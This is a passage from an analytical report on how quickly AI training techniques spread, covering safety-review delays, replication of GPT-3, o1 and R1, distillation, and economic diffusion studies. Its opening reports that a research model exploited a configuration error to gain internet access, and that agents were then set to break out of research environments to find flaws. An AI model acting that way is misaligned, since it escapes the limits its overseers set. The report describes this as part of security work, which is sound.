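A second pause followed in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments and fixed the flaws they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that training restarted on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying the pause lasted 11 days.

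These delays were short compared with a nine-month wait, and at least the August measures were aimed at reinforcement learning, not pretraining. A permanent requirement could add more delay. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about a system's risks, of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI described full safety cases as a goal, since it is difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as in those industries.

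By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to outside users. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that the company's requirements slow releases. The company had also held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra.

If a review adds one month after training, the average wait rises from 9 months to 10. If it also delays the next design freeze by a month, $P$ rises from 6 to 7 and the wait is 10.5. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that pacing means laboratories giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards. In that case $R$ may have no fixed value, because it would depend on what the tests found.

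### Later improvements or fewer improvements?

Latency is the time one improvement takes to get through the process, and throughput is the number of improvements that come out per month. Suppose one technique becomes ready every month and each raises training efficiency by 10 percent. Released models then become about 3.1 times as efficient each year ($1.1^{12}$), whether the wait is 9 months or 12. Lengthening the wait from 9 to 12 months pauses progress for three months, after which growth continues at the old rate. Released models stay three months behind from then on, and would have been about 1.33 times as efficient with the shorter wait ($1.1^3$).

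Training new base models less often has the same effect, if each run can include every technique that is ready. With six months between runs, each new model adds six improvements, and with twelve months it adds twelve. In practice, a run may not be able to include them all, because techniques can interfere with one another and a laboratory may refuse to put more than, say, six untested changes into one expensive run. In that case, going from two runs a year to one would halve the number of improvements adopted each year, as well as making them wait longer.

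OpenAI's restrictions first reduced the compute used for reinforcement learning, and later mostly shifted compute from one group of models to others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that reinforcement-learning compute fell sharply after 20 July, while teams adapted to the new security measures. On 7 August the company added restrictions that applied only to Astra. Over the following week, the GPUs allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent, but the allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the loss. These figures imply that Astra-class models had about a quarter of the allocation beforehand, and that the total fell by only about 2 percent.

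So the August restrictions hardly reduced the amount of computing, though they probably reduced its value, since researchers had presumably preferred to use those GPUs for Astra. A week of data from one company is too little to determine how large that loss was. Monitoring more clearly reduces throughput. OpenAI estimated that monitoring took roughly 20 percent as much compute as the inference (running of models) it covered. With a fixed amount of compute for both, researchers could run only about 83 percent as much inference as they could without monitoring.

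### When models do the research

The argument that a delay leaves growth unchanged assumes that new techniques keep appearing at the same rate whatever models are available. If models do the research, the rate depends on how good they are, and researchers can only use models that already exist. A simple equation for this is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = r\,A(t-\tau)$$

where $A$ is the research ability of the newest models, $r$ is the strength of the feedback and $\tau$ is the delay. Ability grows now at a rate set by what the research of $\tau$ years ago could produce.

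With no delay, $A$ grows as $e^{rt}$. With a delay it can still grow exponentially, but at a lower rate $g$. Substituting $A = e^{gt}$ gives

$$g\,e^{gt} = r\,e^{g(t-\tau)} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad g = r\,e^{-g\tau}.$$

The equation has $g$ on both sides, so it is easiest to solve by trial. For $r = 1$ per year and a delay of one year, $g = 0.57$ works, because $e^{-0.57}$ is also about 0.57. The table also includes a loop with ten times the feedback.

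| Delay | $g$ when $r = 1$ | Doubling time when $r = 1$ | $g$ when $r = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 8.3 months | 10 |
| 1 month | 0.93 | 9.0 months | 6.0 |
| 3 months | 0.82 | 10.2 months | 3.8 |
| 9 months | 0.63 | 13.3 months | 2.1 |
| 12 months | 0.57 | 14.7 months | 1.7 |

A delay reduces the growth rate by a much larger percentage when the feedback loop is fast. A three-month delay cuts the growth rate by 18 percent when $r$ is 1 and by 62 percent when $r$ is 10. With a one-year delay, making the feedback ten times as strong only about triples the growth rate.

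The relevant delay is probably shorter than the wait for a public release. A laboratory can give a new model to its own researchers before outside users get it, which skips part of $R$. Some improvements also arrive through post-training. If half the feedback comes after 3 months and half after a year, $g$ for $r = 1$ is about 0.68, which is closer to the slow case than the fast one.

The equation also leaves out people. In September 2026 OpenAI stated that its staff still set research priorities and judged which results to pursue. As long as much of the research depends on people rather than the latest model, a training delay will mostly postpone progress, as in the steady stream, and reduce its growth rate less than in the table.

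### Davidson's two estimates

Tom Davidson of Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, examined how much retraining would slow a software intelligence explosion. This is a hypothetical period in which AI systems have fully automated AI research and improve their own software faster and faster. His analysis, *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025), is a self-described rough note and reaches two rather different answers.

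The first comes from a simple growth model. Davidson estimated that, ignoring retraining, software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles, though the true number could be as low as 2 or above 10. He then treated each generation of AI as two steps in a row, improving the software and retraining the model. To double the overall pace, both steps have to take half as long. Five doublings of efficiency halve the time needed to improve the software. A sixth halves the retraining time, because the developer can train an equally capable model with half the compute. Including retraining therefore raises the number of doublings needed from five to six.

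If software first takes $T$ months to double and the pace doubles after every $n$ doublings, the total time is roughly

$$nT\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots\right) = 2nT.$$

Going from five to six doublings lengthens the process from $10T$ to $12T$, which is the 20 percent delay that Davidson reports. If one doubling had been enough without retraining, retraining would raise the number to two and the process would take twice as long. As in the delay equation, retraining slows progress more when the loop is fast.

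For his second estimate, Davidson built two spreadsheets. Both begin just after a developer has spent 100 days and $10^{29}$ FLOP training the first AI system that can do all AI research. In one, every software improvement takes effect immediately. In the other, half the compute goes to research and half to continually retraining the model, which improves only as its total effective training grows. Both start with software doubling in about a month, roughly ten times as fast as in 2025. The table gives the months until capability becomes infinite in each spreadsheet (a real system would reach some limit first).

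| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | Retraining, first run of 100 days | Retraining, first run of 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Retraining makes the process take about three times as long after a 100-day run, and about twice as long after a 30-day run in the first two rows.

This is because new training takes a long time to outweigh the old. In the 100-day case, training algorithms are four times as efficient after 60 days, but the new training has raised the model's effective total only from $1.0 \times 10^{29}$ to $1.6 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP. If the same first run had taken 30 days, the developer would have over three times as much computing power, and 60 days of new training would bring the total to about $3.0 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP.

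The two estimates differ mainly in whether training runs have already become shorter when the process begins. The growth model suits a gradual shift to full automation. In that model, developers shorten their training runs little by little as research speeds up, so a 100-day run would have shrunk to about 10 days by the time software improves ten times as fast. The spreadsheet suits a sudden jump, where software is already improving ten times as fast but the run still takes 100 days.

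Davidson left out post-training and more efficient ways of running models, which could allow faster progress without a full retraining. He also left out the time safety tests take, which slows progress.

### Do training runs get shorter?

Training runs have not become shorter so far, at least at Meta. The largest LLaMA model trained for about 21 days in early 2023, and the largest Llama 2 model took the equivalent of 36 days on 2,000 chips. For the largest Llama 3 model, released in July 2024, Meta reported 30.84 million chip-hours, equivalent to 80 days on 16,000 chips. Meta acquired far more computing power over this period but used it to train larger models on more data.

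Developers could have chosen shorter runs. On 100,000 chips of the same kind, roughly the number OpenAI gave for Astra, that Llama 3 run would take 13 days if the work divided perfectly.

They had little reason to, because software was not improving fast enough. A run that must end on a fixed date can start early, and train for longer, or start late, and use better algorithms. If software improves at a rate $s$ and the developer can't update the algorithms once the run has begun, the effective amount of training in a run of length $D$ is proportional to

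$$D\,e^{-sD},$$

which is largest when $D = 1/s$. (Researchers at Epoch AI published an argument of this kind in 2022.) Davidson's figures imply that software efficiency was doubling about every ten months in 2025, so the best length would be about 14 months, far longer than the runs developers actually do. If it doubled every month, the best length would be about 44 days, and a 100-day run would produce only about 60 percent as much effective training by the same date.

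This supports Davidson's assumption that runs would shorten as research sped up, so Meta's lengthening runs are not strong evidence against it. But developers could shorten runs only so far. LLaMA's 350,000 training steps took about 5 seconds each. Finishing them in one day would require a step every quarter of a second, including all communication between chips. Larger batches reduce the number of steps, but beyond a certain size they waste compute. Davidson acknowledges that retraining could slow the process much more if developers can't spread the work over enough chips.

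Better training algorithms also don't shorten safety reviews. A developer might cut its training runs to ten days and still spend a month checking each new model before letting it do research. In the fast loop above, with $r = 10$, that month alone would reduce the growth rate from 10 to 6.

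## How quickly do rival laboratories reproduce a released recipe?

Rivals can reproduce a published recipe within weeks if the training runs are small. DeepSeek described how it trained its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, and eight weeks later another team reported slightly better results from the same base model. OpenAI's GPT-3, published in May 2020, cost far more to copy. Meta's replica came out 23 months later, although the team built it in less than three months.

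A laboratory can also catch up without reproducing a released recipe. It may develop its own methods, as rivals had to when OpenAI kept the recipe for its o1 model secret, or it may train its model on a stronger model's answers, which is usually called distillation. All three routes can produce the same benchmark scores, but only reproduction shows how fast a technique passes between laboratories.

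### GPT-3 and its replica

In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022), Ben Cottier used case studies to examine who matched GPT-3 and when. OpenAI had published the model's design and settings, but not its parameters or training code. DeepMind had trained a better model, Gopher, by December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. The first successful copy of GPT-3 itself was Meta's OPT-175B, released in May 2022. Its accuracy was about 2 percent lower on the 14 benchmarks both teams reported.

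| Cottier's estimates | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| All compute, including experiments | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Length of the project | 92 days | 78 days |

The costs are rough. The $49 million, for example, could be anything from $15 million to $130 million.

Meta started work on OPT-175B about 16 months after the GPT-3 paper came out. It finished training the model 78 days later and published it about four months after that. Waiting made the job cheaper, since Meta trained on A100 chips, which can be up to six times as efficient as the V100s OpenAI had used.

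Cottier concluded that the cost of compute was the main obstacle for others trying to replicate GPT-3, followed by a shortage of engineers who had trained models of that size. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, tried to replicate it with donated computing power and got as far as a model with 20 billion parameters.

DeepMind and Google already had the chips, data and engineers, but mainly lacked the conviction that a much larger language model would be worth the money. DeepMind, which was already moving in that direction, needed seven months, while Google took about 18 months to produce PaLM. Cottier guessed that if OpenAI had published nothing, someone else would have discovered what GPT-3 showed six months later, with a range of 1 to 18 months.

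Missing details were a surprisingly small obstacle to replication. The lack of public training code delayed Meta by about two weeks and EleutherAI by about two months, and knowing all of GPT-3's settings saved perhaps 8 percent of the compute needed to copy it. By 2020 many people knew how to train a dense Transformer, so a competent team could work out most of the missing details itself.

Training GPT-3 took about $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, which 4,096 H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed could now do in about two days.

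### Matching o1 without a recipe

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. The model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and OpenAI said that it had learned to do so through reinforcement learning. The company published test results but no algorithm, data or settings, and hid the raw reasoning from users. Other reasoning models soon followed:

| Model | Developer | Release | Months after o1-preview |
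|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | November 2024 | 2 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | November 2024 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | December 2024 | 3 |
| R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 2025 | 5 |

The table shows when each company had a reasoning model, not when that model matched o1. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) combines several benchmarks into one score, on which R1 was 12 points behind o1. By this measure, open models didn't match o1 until DeepSeek's updated R1 of May 2025, a lag of 8.5 months.

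The release dates may also greatly overstate how long laboratories take to reproduce a method. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho mentions a rumour, which he finds plausible, that Anthropic had reimplemented reasoning models about two weeks after o1's announcement. If it is true, Anthropic spent less than a tenth of its five months getting the method to work at all, and the rest improving it and turning it into a product.

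Before o1 was released, the major laboratories were already publishing research on letting models compute for longer before answering, and DeepSeek had described its reinforcement-learning algorithm in February 2024, seven months earlier. Some of the rival models may therefore have appeared even without o1. But o1 showed everyone that the approach worked, which was a good reason to move people and chips onto it.

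In late 2020, DeepMind showed that its AlphaFold 2 system could predict the shapes of proteins, but at first it revealed only the outline of the design. Seven months later, in July 2021, a small academic team published a rival, RoseTTAFold, on the same day as DeepMind's full paper. RoseTTAFold came close to AlphaFold 2 but did not match it, scoring about 80 on a measure of accuracy where AlphaFold 2 scored about 90.

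### What the R1 paper left out

DeepSeek published R1's parameters and most of the recipe, including the algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model being trained writes a group of $G$ answers, and software gives each one a reward $r_i$, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The algorithm then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

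$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

If 4 of 16 answers are correct, each correct one gets an advantage $A_i$ of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network to estimate how good an answer should be. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves the computation needed to train that network.

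To avoid changing the model too much at once, GRPO limits the credit for each token. Leaving out a further term that keeps the model close to its starting point, training maximizes

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

where $T_i$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$ and $\rho_{i,t}$ is a token's new probability divided by its old one. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, the model gets no extra credit for making a good token more than 20 percent more likely in one round.

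Within a week of the release of DeepSeek's R1, researchers at Berkeley reported that a model with 3 billion parameters had learned to check its own work on a number puzzle, using less than $30 of computing. This confirmed the basic idea but left open whether outsiders could match R1's results on hard problems.

A team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University tried this in March, in *DAPO* (2025). DeepSeek had reported that reinforcement learning alone took Qwen2.5-32B, an open base model from Alibaba, to 47 percent on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students. The DAPO team began with plain GRPO on the same base model and reached only 30. It then added five changes, one after another:

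| Version | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| + ignore answers cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| + allow larger increases for unlikely tokens | 38 |
| + penalize answers gradually as they near the limit | 41 |
| + give every token equal weight | 42 |
| + skip questions the model always or never gets right | 50 |

The last change gave the largest gain, and the formula for $A_i$ shows why it might help. When the 16 answers to a question are all right or all wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from those answers, and the computation used to generate them is wasted. As the model improves, it gets all 16 answers right on more questions, so the team kept drawing new questions until the batch was full of ones with both right and wrong answers.

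The change for unlikely tokens raised the upper limit on how much a token's probability can grow in each round from 20 to 28 percent. A token with a probability of 1 percent can then reach about 12 percent after ten rounds instead of 6, which makes it easier for the model to adopt new lines of reasoning. Giving tokens equal weight removes the factor $1/T_i$, which had made each token in a 10,000-token answer count a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token answer.

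None of these changes is a deep idea, but a capable team that followed the published algorithm without them fell 17 points short. Anyone who tested only plain GRPO would have badly underestimated the method. The missing details made a much larger difference than Cottier found with GPT-3, probably because far fewer people had experience with this kind of training.

However, the result doesn't establish what DeepSeek left out. The DAPO team used its own training questions and found its own fixes, and DeepSeek may have solved the same problems differently. As with the badly tuned versions of AdamW, some of the 17 points could come from a weak starting configuration. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the lead of 50 to 47 amounts to less than one problem, even though the team averaged 32 attempts at each. The more convincing improvement is that *DAPO* needed half as many training steps as DeepSeek.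 The team also released its code and data, so the next group could start from a recipe that scored 50 instead of 30.

### Copying answers instead of methods

DeepSeek itself showed that distillation can be much faster than reinforcement learning. It fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on about 800,000 examples, mostly written by R1, and the model scored 72.6 on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning on the same base model reached 47 at DeepSeek and 50 in the DAPO experiments.

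The examples come to about 4 billion tokens, so one pass through them takes about

$$6 \times 32\ \text{billion} \times 4\ \text{billion} \approx 7.7 \times 10^{20}\ \text{FLOP},$$

or roughly eight hours on 64 H100s. A laboratory could release such a model within days, and its score would say nothing about whether the laboratory could have trained R1. There are limits to what a small model can absorb, though. The version with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9.

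Many projects mix the two approaches. In February 2025 another Berkeley team used reinforcement learning on a small budget to raise that 1.5-billion-parameter model's score to 43.1. Because the team started from a model already trained to imitate R1, its result can't be compared directly with DAPO's.

It is hard to tell how much companies distil from their competitors. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and alleges that MiniMax collected at least 10 million exchanges. If each exchange had about 10,000 tokens, which is a guess, the total would be 100 billion, 25 times as much text as in DeepSeek's own distillation. However, a review of Kimi K3 in the newsletter Interconnects argued that such copying contributed at most a small part of that model's ability.

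Epoch AI's Anson Ho guesses, with low confidence, that distillation can make up for some, but not all, of a tenfold disadvantage in compute. A developer that wants its model to reason well in many settings probably still has to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning, so even a company that distils heavily may have to reproduce the recipe.

### Reusing DeepSeek-V3's design

An open-weight model's architecture is the easiest part to copy, because anyone can read it from the published files. DeepSeek-V3 combines latent attention with 256 small experts in most layers, of which each token uses eight, plus one that every token uses. Several later models follow the same plan:

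| Model | Developer | Release | Months after DeepSeek-V3 | Parameters (total / active) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonlight | Moonshot AI | February 2025 | 2 | 16 billion / 3 billion |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | July 2025 | 7 | 1 trillion / 32 billion |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | December 2025 | 12 | 675 billion / 41 billion |
| GLM-5 | Z.ai | February 2026 | 14 | 744 billion / 40 billion |

Moonshot made a few changes to DeepSeek's design for K2, such as using 384 experts and half as many attention heads. Mistral used fewer but larger experts, and Z.ai added DeepSeek's later sparse attention. Staying so close to the original was attractive partly because popular serving software already supported it, which saved a good deal of integration time.

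These companies still had to train their own models after copying the design. Epoch AI estimates that training K2 took about 90% as much compute as training DeepSeek-V3. Ho points out more generally that a company that understood a rival's methods on the day of release would still need perhaps three months for a training run. He also notes that MiniMax and Z.ai spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that copying does not remove most of the need for testing.

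Moonshot had the design working in a small model within two months, so the seven months to K2 mostly reflect how long it takes to test and train a large one.

### The gap between open and closed models

Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, they took the best open model available and found the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was three months in an earlier study covering 2023 to October 2025.

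The phrase "not significantly better" makes the test lenient. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 in April 2026, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. By score alone, K2.6 was at least five months behind when it was released. When Edwards and Emberson required the open model to score strictly higher, the average gap grew to six months.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models on hacking tasks in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on 70 short tasks. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI had earlier measured gaps of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September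 2025.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a newer figure, from October, of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 in a joint British and American test but was still far behind the leading US models.

These numbers do not measure how long it takes to reproduce a frontier model. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 equalled Claude Opus 4.6 on the short tasks, but Z.ai did not reproduce Opus 4.6, because Anthropic has never published how it trained that model. Z.ai used some mixture of its own methods, published techniques and possibly distillation, and the score alone is not enough to tell how much each contributed.

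Compute also affects the gap. If an open laboratory learned every closed laboratory's techniques the moment they worked, but had a tenth of the chips, it would still release weaker models and appear to be months behind, although its diffusion time was zero. With enough chips, it might match the closed laboratories while using older techniques.

Benchmarks add a bias of their own. *How far behind are open models?* found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones, presumably because developers can train for tests they have seen. (Some of the difference may come from outside companies running the open models badly in the private tests.)

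The trend is also unclear. Cloutier and colleagues claim that open models take half as long to catch up in each new era of AI. Their times of 8.5 months for o1 and 4.8 months for Claude Opus 4.5 fit that claim, but their 6 months for GPT-5.2, from the same period as Opus 4.5, would be a much smaller improvement. Epoch's average gap grew slightly. The two measures can disagree because Cloutier and colleagues measure the time needed to match a particular model, while Epoch measures the distance to a frontier that keeps moving.

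Both also measure from release, so when a closed laboratory delays releasing a model, its rivals look faster than they are. OpenAI released GPT-4 seven months after training it, so a competitor that matched it a year after release would have done so about 19 months after OpenAI finished training it.

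## How do these lags compare with technology diffusion elsewhere in the economy?

On average, countries began using major technologies about 45 years after their invention, and academic science takes about 20 years to raise productivity in manufacturing. Frontier AI developers look extremely fast next to these figures, which describe whole economies. The spread of a technique among rival firms in one industry is a fairer comparison. In coal, steel, railways and brewing, important innovations typically took five to ten years to reach half the firms. RMSNorm may have taken about five years to become common in open-weight models.

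### Hybrid corn and the S-shaped curve

The share of people or firms using a new technology often follows an S-shaped curve. It rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears its limit. The economist Zvi Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, used one such curve, the logistic, to describe how American farmers switched to hybrid corn:

$$P(t) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-(a+bt)}}, \qquad \frac{dP}{dt} = b\,P\left(1 - \frac{P}{K}\right)$$

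$P$ is the share of corn land planted with hybrids in year $t$, $K$ is the ceiling, $b$ is the speed, and $a$ fixes the curve's position in time. Growth is fastest halfway to the ceiling. Because the curve never reaches zero, Griliches dated the start of adoption to when it passes 10 percent of the ceiling, which is $t = (-2.2 - a)/b$.

| State | Start | Speed ($b$) | Ceiling | Years from 10 to 90 percent of the ceiling |
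|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 1936 | 1.02 | 100% | 4.3 |
| Texas | 1944 | 0.55 | 78% | 8.0 |
| Alabama | 1948 | 0.51 | 80% | 8.6 |

The last column is $2\ln 9 / b$. For Iowa, the fitted curve gives 5 percent in 1935 and 90 percent in 1940, and the actual shares were 6 and 90 percent.

Griliches explained the three numbers separately. The start depended mainly on seed producers, because breeders had to develop suitable hybrids for each region. Producers went first to the areas where they expected to earn the most, and good hybrids for the South appeared only in the mid-1940s. Alabama's late start is therefore weak evidence about its farmers' willingness to change. Similarly, engineers could not use a fast attention kernel for the H100 until someone had written one.

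The speed of adoption depended more on the farmers. Hybrid corn yielded about 15 to 20 percent more everywhere, so the gain was worth more on land that already produced a lot. Griliches (1960) added in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* that people notice large differences sooner. Almost no farmers planted hybrids on all their corn land the first time they tried them. AI developers likewise start with small trials.

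Adoption of hybrid corn leveled off below 100 percent where hybrids were unprofitable, such as on dry land in western Kansas. Adoption of some AI techniques will probably also level off at a low share, because rival methods do the same job.

Hybrid corn also had a long history before its adoption curve began. George Shull proposed crossing inbred lines in 1908, but the seed was too expensive to produce. Donald Jones solved this in 1918 by crossing two hybrids with each other. A little hybrid seed went on sale in Connecticut in 1920, but Iowa took another 16 years to reach 10 percent adoption.

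An AI technique's first frontier use is near the bottom of the adoption curve, and it becomes the default past the middle. But fitting a logistic curve to frontier developers would mean little because there are so few of them. If there were ten, each adoption would raise the share using the technique by 10 percentage points.

### Profit and the size of the investment

Mansfield (1961), in *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation*, studied how twelve innovations spread among firms in four industries. They included the continuous mining machine in coal and the wide strip mill in steel. In his model, the fraction of remaining firms that adopt an innovation in a given period depends on how many already use it, how profitable it is and how large an investment it requires. If $m$ of $n$ firms use it, a simple version is

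$$\frac{1}{n-m}\,\frac{dm}{dt} = b\,\frac{m}{n}$$

which again produces a logistic curve. The speed $b$ is higher for more profitable innovations and lower for those that need a larger investment. According to Metcalfe, in *Ed Mansfield and the Diffusion of Innovation* (2005), these two factors accounted for about nine tenths of the variation in speed. Twelve innovations are a small sample, but Mansfield's later work on other industries pointed the same way.

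Several of the AI cases fit this explanation. Residual connections and FlashAttention offered large gains for little work and spread within months. RMSNorm, which saved little, and mixture-of-experts, which needed a large, risky investment, both took more than two years.

Multi-query attention, which was also adopted slowly despite being easy to add, fits the pattern only if its benefit was small until companies had many users to serve. That may well be true, but one could explain any slow case afterwards by assuming its benefit was small. A proper test would need estimates of each technique's benefit and cost made before anyone knew its lag.

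Firms can also take years to complete a change after they begin it. Metcalfe describes a later study by Mansfield of 30 randomly chosen railways, over 70 percent of which took more than eight years to switch completely to diesel locomotives. An AI developer's base models are a little like old locomotives, but leading open-weight developers have replaced theirs about every ten months, and a new model can use a technique in every layer from the start.

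### Lags of 17, 20 and 45 years

The 45-year figure comes from *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010), which studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) explains that a technology's diffusion curves have much the same shape in different countries. Economists can therefore estimate how late the technology arrived in a country from how far that country's curve is shifted to the right. A lower curve means the country uses the technology less intensively.

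The average adoption lag across countries can be long even when the first country adopts a technology quickly. If a technology reached three countries after 5, 40 and 90 years, the average lag would be 45 years, even though the first country waited only 5. A frontier AI developer is more like that first country than the average one. Comin and Hobijn found that newer technologies spread faster than older ones, so an average over two centuries probably overstates how long a new technology would take to spread now.

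*Fundamental Stocks of Knowledge and Productivity Growth* (Adams, 1990) compared the accumulated stock of academic science with manufacturing productivity and found a lag of roughly 20 years between the appearance of research and its effect on productivity. The lag was about 10 years for academic technology, such as engineering, and about 30 for science that reached an industry through other industries. These lags end when productivity rises, which is later than first use, so the equivalent for the Transformer would run from the 2017 paper to a measurable rise in productivity at firms that use language models.

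In medicine, people often say that research takes 17 years to reach patients. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed 23 papers on such lags and found that few were comparable, because the papers measured different things between different points in time. *How long does biomedical research take?* notes that three studies arrived at 17 years while measuring different, overlapping parts of the process, so their agreement is partly a coincidence and is weak evidence of a typical lag.

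*From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* examines how the wait for a vaccine could shrink from 17 years to 17 months. The first COVID-19 vaccines came into use in December 2020, within a year of the virus's genome being published. But they depended on much older research, and the lag is decades long if counted from that research. The lags for LSTMs and mixture-of-experts also depend on where the count starts.

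### Electric motors and the factories around them

Paul David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, used electricity to show how slowly a plainly useful technology can spread. New York and London had generating stations by 1881. In 1899, electric motors still provided less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories, and they needed about two more decades to reach 50 percent. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 percent, that is a speed of

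$$b \approx \frac{\ln 19}{20} \approx 0.15\ \text{per year},$$

about a seventh of the speed of hybrid corn in Iowa. At that rate, going from 10 to 90 percent would take 30 years.

The main obstacle was factory design. According to a History News Network article on David's work, owners had built their factories on several floors around one large steam engine, which drove all the machines through belts. Replacing the engine with a large electric motor left the belts and the layout unchanged. Electricity was much more useful once each machine had its own motor and owners could arrange the building around the flow of work. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) links the rapid growth of manufacturing productivity after the First World War to these new factories, which needed less capital and made workers more productive.

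AI techniques also depend on other changes, or complements, and this dependence held back LSTMs and mixture-of-experts. However, AI developers can usually replace their chips and software much sooner than a factory owner could replace a building.

### How soon do rivals find out?

In a 1985 study of 100 American firms, Mansfield found that rivals generally learned within about 12 to 18 months that a firm had decided to develop a new product or process. Details of how the product or process worked generally leaked out within about a year.

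Rivals can learn how a published AI technique works almost immediately, because the paper contains the main details. Mansfield's result is more relevant to methods that laboratories keep secret. Rivals released reasoning models two to five months after OpenAI's o1-preview, which looks faster than the spread of information among the firms Mansfield studied. But OpenAI must have decided to develop o1 some time before its release, and it is not publicly known when its rivals first heard of the project.

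Some citation studies find longer lags than those in deep learning, and others find similar ones. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* found that the most common lag before one firm cited another's scientific papers was 3.3 years, compared with 4.8 years for technology. Caballero and Jaffe found a mean lag of one to two years in the diffusion of knowledge. Citations probably overstate the time it takes to learn of an idea, because researchers also need time to use it and publish their own results.

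Companies that know how a product works still need time and money to copy it. In *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, Mansfield describes a study of 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. Imitators needed on average about 70 percent of the innovator's time and 65 percent of its costs. For about one product in seven, imitation cost at least as much as the original innovation, often because the innovator had practical know-how that its patents did not reveal.

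Using newer chips, Meta replicated GPT-3 in about 85 percent of the time OpenAI's project took but, by rough estimates, at only 12 percent of the cost.

### Which of these cases does a frontier laboratory resemble?

Frontier laboratories have most in common with the firms in Mansfield's studies. The laboratories are few and compete fiercely, and their researchers can read and judge a new paper themselves. Mansfield reports that firms with large research budgets tend to adopt other people's technology quickly, because their own research helps them evaluate it.

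AI techniques should spread faster than the innovations of 1961 because copying code costs almost nothing, whereas a steel company had to buy a new mill. AI developers still have to pay to test a technique and to train a new model.

A comparison also has to use the same end point on both sides:

| End point | Elsewhere in the economy | AI techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals know how it works | about 1 year (Mansfield) | almost at once, if published |
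| First commercial or frontier use | 2 years for hybrid corn, from 1918 | median of 1.5 years in the leading open-weight models studied |
| Use by about half the firms, or common use | 5–10 years (Metcalfe) | up to 5.4 years for RMSNorm, up to 3.1 for grouped-query attention |
| Effect on productivity | about 20 years (Adams) | no comparable estimate |

AI techniques look less exceptional here than they do next to the 45-year average. Judging by the third row, they spread perhaps two or three times as fast as Mansfield's innovations, but this is a very rough estimate. The two AI figures are upper limits, and "common use" among open-weight models does not necessarily mean use by half of all frontier developers. Both groups also leave out innovations that failed.

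The economic studies do support the narrower prediction that techniques will start spreading sooner if they are cheap to try and have a large, visible benefit. Mansfield adds that an innovation spreads more slowly if it requires new knowledge or coordination among several organizations. A technique that needs both new chips and new software is therefore likely to spread slowly even if every laboratory wants it.

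### Ordinary firms' use of AI

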